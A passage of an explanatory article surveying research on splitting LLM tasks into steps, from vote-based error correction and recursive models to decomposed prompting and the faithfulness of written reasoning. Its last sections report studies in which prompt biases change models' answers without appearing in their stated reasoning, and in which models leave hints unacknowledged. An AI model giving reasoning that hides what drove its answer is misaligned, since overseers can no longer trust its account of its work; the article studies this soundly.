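Splitting a task into many calls also creates many chances to fail. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For 1,000 steps, the chance that all succeed is about 1 in 23,000.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called MAKER, which gives each model call exactly one step. MAKER decides each step by vote, sampling answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other.

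Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the model gives the right one with probability *p*, and each vote is independent. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winning side always has exactly *k* more votes, so the right answer's odds are (*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the power of *k*. This gives the formula that Meyerson and colleagues use:

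*P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)*

With *p* = 0.99, the odds are multiplied by 99 for each extra vote of lead:

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Average votes per step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
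| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes about a third more work and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works best on very small steps. If each call handled 1,000 steps, two samples would rarely agree on all of them. At 99% reliability per step, the paper's cost formula implies that this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on every step.

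The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models from 2025 usually solved it with up to five or six disks but failed abruptly with more. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning that made an error on roughly one step in 1,000. According to the formula, the team's lead of three had about a 99.9% chance of success at that error rate.

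That figure assumes independent errors, which was not true of a few steps. One step took 18 rounds of voting. In both wrong answers that the team printed for it, the model had read a peg upside down and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. If the model makes such a mistake more often than it gets the step right, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs of confusion. This did more to prevent repeated errors on the same step than to lower the average error rate.

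The researchers decomposed the task themselves. They fixed the size of each step in advance and put the full strategy in every prompt: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each call only had to apply this rule to the current position and write down the resulting position. The team acknowledges that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably. MAKER therefore solves the problem of accumulating errors for tasks that someone already knows how to divide.

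In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini also had to find the decomposition. It split multiplication problems into simpler ones, with votes on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is promising, but there are also well-known ways to split multiplication problems.

### Letting the model decide what to delegate

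*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves the splitting to the model for tasks in general. A recursive language model stores the user's input as a variable in a Python environment, outside the model's context. The model first sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece, often in a loop. The results stay in variables, so the main model doesn't have to read them all. The harness that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained in 2026 works similarly.

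Unlike in Decomposed Prompting, the model does the decomposer's work and writes the handlers' prompts. People write one general set of instructions for all tasks.

The main tests used GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini for the smaller calls. Answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions are spread over several of 1,000 documents, and CodeQA questions are about large codebases. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every line of a long text and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries. The coding agent in the table, OpenCode, also had the input in a file outside its context.

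| Benchmark | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Coding agent | Recursive, no sub-calls | Recursive, one level | Recursive, up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| CodeQA | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

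GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input exceeded its 272,000-token limit. Keeping the text outside the context solved most of that problem, and separate calls added little. The coding agent did slightly better. Separate calls helped much more on the two OOLONG tests, where the model has to use almost all of the input. The OOLONG-Pairs result is striking because the input fits easily into GPT-5's context, though the test has only 20 questions.

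The model has to be good at writing code. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, one level of calls raised the OOLONG score from 36.0 to 48.0, but allowing two levels lowered it to 26.0. The model often made syntax errors, and deeper calls repeated the problem. Without an extra warning in its instructions, it also made thousands of calls for simple tasks. Costs vary widely even with GPT-5. A typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer made the average higher.

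Models also do not always split problems well. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. The recursive setup raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, and adding human hints about how to decompose the problems raised it to 65.6%. Without the hints, the recursive setup raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding the hints brought mathematics up to 32.0%.

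### What nested calls can do in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) mathematically studies a simpler design, in which a model can call itself on a subproblem in a fresh context. Only the answer returns to the calling context. The other contexts are stored, so the model only has to read one at a time.

Suppose the active context can hold *S* tokens, including the input. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning keeps every step in the context, which limits the computation to roughly *S* steps. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that a model using nested calls can carry out computations whose length grows exponentially with *S*, which would need an exponentially larger context without those calls.

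This requires deep nesting. With a fixed number of levels, the calls can do no more than a model that keeps summarizing its notes and deleting the originals. The number of levels may have to grow exponentially, and so may the running time, especially if the model solves the same subproblem repeatedly. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it or that a real model will make no mistakes.

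The limit on shallow nesting is compatible with the OOLONG-Pairs result, where one level of calls scored 58.0 and an agent that summarized its context scored 0.1. The theory describes what an ideal model could do with a context large enough for the whole input. Actual models lose details when they summarize and get worse at using a long context well before it is full, so even shallow calls can help them a great deal.

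In the experiments that accompany the proof, a conventional solver supplied the decompositions. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the solver's step-by-step search through logic puzzles, which ask whether any set of choices satisfies all the conditions. The model then correctly answered 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, though it had seen no hard puzzles in training. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models did worse, but they were given only a prompt, without training on the solver's method.

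In a follow-up study, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared separate contexts with one long context more directly by training small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. They trained a chain-of-thought version and a recursive version on the same worked solutions. The chain-of-thought version had the entire solution so far in its context, while the recursive version had only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on problems no longer than those in training. On problems with solutions 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the recursive version scored 99.6% and the chain-of-thought version 14.2%.

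The extra text had let the chain-of-thought version learn shortcuts. In one test, the researchers arranged the training data so that a value from an earlier step always equalled the final answer. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought version still gave the earlier value 93% of the time and was right on only 7% of the problems. The recursive version, which did not receive that value, was right on 87%.

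This may be partly why the 2022 handlers beat a single prompt with the same procedure, although those models learned from a few exemplars rather than from training. But separate contexts do not help with unfamiliar subproblems. Once the solutions were more than five times the training limit, some of the subproblems were also longer than any in training, and the recursive version's accuracy fell to 76.4%.

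## Does breaking a question up still help the strongest models?

Supplying the strongest models of 2025 with subquestions barely improved their accuracy on short factual questions, and sometimes lowered it. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six multi-hop datasets, including Bamboogle. The models had no search tool, so they answered from memory.

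The researchers prepared a decomposition of every question and checked it by hand. For example, they split the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital into three: which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is furthest north. They then compared three ways of asking:

- **Direct:** the model receives only the original question.
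- **One call:** the model receives all the subquestions and answers them in a single response.
- **Separate calls:** the model answers each subquestion in a new call, which contains earlier answers where needed but not the original question.

| Model | Bamboogle, direct | One call | Separate calls | MuSiQue, direct | One call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
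| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 23.1% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 24.5% | 34.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Putting all the subquestions in one call raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on Bamboogle by 26.8 points, but raised GPT-5.1's by only 3.2 points, or four questions out of 123. On MuSiQue, using separate calls lowered GPT-5.1's score by 7.8 points.

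The other datasets show much the same pattern. On average across all six datasets, the six smaller models gained 10 to 12 points with one call. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than one point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost three. With separate calls, the three stronger models each lost between three and four points.

Subquestions can lower accuracy because a wrong answer to the first one can make the later answers wrong too. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right birth date for the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* when it answered directly. When it worked through subquestions, it named the wrong artist and gave that man's date of birth. Answering each subquestion in a separate call probably does more harm because the model can't use the rest of the question to interpret a vague subquestion or notice a mistake.

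### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, so it was already reasoning before its "direct" answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model. The instructions asked every model for only a short final answer, so the smaller models wrote no steps. For them, the experiment compares intermediate steps with no steps, while for GPT-5.1 it compares the researchers' steps with the model's own.

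Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting might therefore have helped the smaller models just as much. The study did not test it. In the 2023 experiments by Shao and colleagues, however, chain-of-thought prompting raised a GPT-3 model's Bamboogle score slightly more than subquestions raised Qwen2.5-72B's.

Models that already reason have less to gain from such prompts. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that chain-of-thought prompts gave reasoning models only marginal benefits and made them take 20% to 80% longer. The effect varies by model and task. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which then more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

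The one-call prompt also contained a few exemplars that the direct prompt lacked, and some of its gain may come from them. The exemplars cannot account for all of the gain, because separate calls helped the smaller models without any.

Finally, the models were given the decompositions, so their own planning was not tested. A plan is fairly easy to find for most questions of this kind. On the harder problems of LongCoT-Mini, GPT-5.2 did better with human hints about how to split the work. Strong models can still benefit from a good decomposition that they would not have found themselves.

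### Training models to decompose

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have learned to take the necessary steps without being prompted to. The companies that make those models keep most of their training methods secret, but *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train small open models to break up tasks that involve tool use, rather than factual questions. In τ-bench, one of the paper's tests, a model handles customer requests for a shop or an airline and must call the right functions in the right order.

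Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, did badly on tasks that ran over several turns of conversation. It wrote a great deal of reasoning, but it mostly went back over its own work and rarely split the task into parts. Decomposition prompts improved its results, so the team trained it to decompose tasks without them:

1. The model receives a task together with its correct solution and splits the task into subtasks.
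2. It solves the subtasks separately, writing out its reasoning and its function calls.
3. A program joins the pieces into one continuous response and keeps it only if it passes a check against the correct solution.
4. The model trains on 40,000 such responses, this time with only the task in the prompt.

This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from text it generated. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 33.0% to 57.5% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.8%. Without self-distillation, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 26.8%, so rewarding correct calls was not enough to teach this model to decompose.

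Self-distillation also made the model reflect less and earn nearly the same reward on every attempt at a task, which left reinforcement learning with few differences to learn from. The team therefore added a bonus that favours words the model is unsure about. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning after self-distillation, this raised the τ-bench score from 45.2% to 47.6% but lowered the multi-turn score from 67.4% to 63.8%. With or without the bonus, the trained model did far better than the original, which scored 29.0% on τ-bench.

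### Using disagreement to detect errors

Madhwal and colleagues propose another use for decomposition in strong models, which they call disagreement-based abstention. The model answers a question twice, once directly and once through subquestions, and replies "I don't know" if the answers disagree. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact, but may differ if it is guessing.

On MuSiQue, 53.9% of GPT-5.1's direct answers were correct. The one-call version gave the same answer as the direct prompt on 64.9% of the questions, and about 70% of those shared answers were correct. If the model abstained when the two differed, it would avoid 59% of its errors, but a quarter of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

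The researchers compared this with two methods that use less compute. In one, they asked the model whether it was sure of its answer, and in the other, they told it in advance that it could say "I don't know". The table gives GPT-5.1's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A high score means a method rejects most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones.

| Dataset | "Are you sure?" | Permission to say "I don't know" | Disagreement | Disagreement or "not sure" |
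|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| MuSiQue | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| FRAMES | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CRAG | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Disagreement did worse on CRAG because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Asking the model whether it was sure caught some of these errors, so combining the two methods worked best there. F1 also depends on how many answers are wrong, while AUROC depends less on this. Across the six datasets, disagreement had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.81, and "Are you sure?" had one between 0.61 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

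Self-consistency, which samples several direct answers and counts how many agree, is a closer competitor. The researchers first had the model abstain unless at least four of seven answers matched, and this caught only 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue. But four is a lenient threshold, and when they tuned it, usually to six or seven, self-consistency beat disagreement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average F1 of 0.67 against 0.61 across three datasets. Disagreement still did better on three open models, and the researchers did not try the tuned version on GPT-5.1. It is therefore unclear whether, for the strongest models, subquestions detect errors any better than asking the same question several times.

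Disagreement used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer and self-consistency used 6.5 times as many, while "Are you sure?" used 1.3 times as many.

Disagreement between the direct and decomposed answers also does not show which one to trust. When GPT-5.1's answers differed, both were wrong 67% of the time, only the direct answer was right 18% of the time, and only the decomposed answer was right 15% of the time. Most of these errors probably came from missing knowledge, which splitting the question cannot supply.

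### Do subquestions make reasoning more faithful?

A model's written reasoning is useful for checking the model only if the reasoning is faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether breaking a question into subquestions makes reasoning more faithful in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tasks and a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which is long obsolete.

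One study compared chain-of-thought prompting with two forms of decomposition. In the first, the model writes and answers its subquestions in one context, much as in Self-Ask. In the second, called factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context that does not contain the original question.

One of their questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model writes two subquestions about when each band formed. It answers each in a separate fresh context, giving 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. The model then receives a final prompt with the original question and both answers, and chooses "yes".

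The researchers tested whether the model relied on its reasoning by having it add a mistake to one step and rewrite the steps that followed. They then asked for the answer again. If the answer rarely changes, the written steps probably have little influence on it.

The researchers also put a bias into the prompt. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct answer to every example in the prompt is "A". They found no mention of either bias in the reasoning they read, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the bias affected the model's answers without being disclosed in its written reasoning.

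| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Factored decomposition did best on both tests of faithfulness but lost much of the benefit of reasoning. It scored only about two points higher than few-shot prompting without reasoning, which scored 79.7%.

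The bias figures average the two versions, and nearly all of the effect came from the user's suggestion. That suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with chain-of-thought prompting, 29.1 with subquestions in one context and 9.2 with factored decomposition. In a fresh context, the model sees only the question of when The Shins formed, so the user's opinion cannot affect the date it gives. Some bias remains because the model still sees the suggestion when it writes the subquestions and when it chooses the final answer.

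When the subquestions are all in one context, the model can see the user's suggested answer throughout. This explains why that version lacked the protection of factored decomposition, but not why it did worse than chain-of-thought prompting. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected it to do better, because a biased set of subquestions should be harder to write than a biased chain of reasoning. They did not explain the result. The model may have chosen subquestions that favoured the user's answer, but they did not test this.

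The effect of inserted mistakes depends on how hard the task is. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, which was fairly easy for the model, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When they made the same kind of numerical change in both, mistakes still led to wrong answers 16 times as often on BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic as on GSM8K. A low rate may therefore mean only that the model could solve the problem without its written steps. A model with a high rate follows those steps closely, which is a drawback when they are wrong.

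Jia and Mu also object to asking for the answer in a separate turn, as the 2023 experiment did, because the model can then work out the answer again from the question. All three methods in that experiment shared this weakness, so it is more likely to have affected the size of the figures than the ranking of the methods.

### Answers that do not match their subquestions

A model that can follow subquestions may not use the same steps when it answers without them. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B two-hop questions with the two documents needed to answer them, sometimes in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position as chief of protocol. The researchers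 also asked each subquestion separately.

The model failed the first subquestion in 33% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly, when the question was in Chinese and the documents were in a mixture of languages. The figure was 7% when everything was in English. The model also answered both subquestions correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the full question wrong.

The model seems to have used information from the first document that it could not reliably state when asked. Removing words from that document affected how likely the model was to give the correct answer, and adding other documents on similar topics lowered its scores sharply. Some apparent failures may also be correct names in the wrong language, because the scoring compared words.

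Supplying the subquestions improved scores in every language. On questions where the model had answered both parts correctly but got the full question wrong, the average score rose from 7.2% to 39.8%. Written subquestions can therefore guide a model to an answer without showing how it would have answered on its own.

### Faithfulness in reasoning models

No one appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison of decomposition methods on reasoning models. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a suitable test, in which researchers insert an altered step into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. However, the paper does not compare forms of decomposition.

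Breaking a question up should still protect the strongest models from bias, at least partly, since a suggestion cannot influence a call that does not contain it. It may not make them more sensitive to mistakes, because reasoning models are better at recovering from them. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek carried fewer of the inserted mistakes through to its answer.

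Tests of ordinary written reasoning have had mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence at a time from their reasoning. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on sentiment classification and school mathematics. Both tasks are easy for such models, so this fits Jia and Mu's finding. Some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. In *RFEval* (2026), however, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made reasoning less faithful in both of the 7-billion-parameter model families tested.

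The choice of test can greatly change the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the responses the hint had influenced, whereas an earlier study found 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed between the studies.
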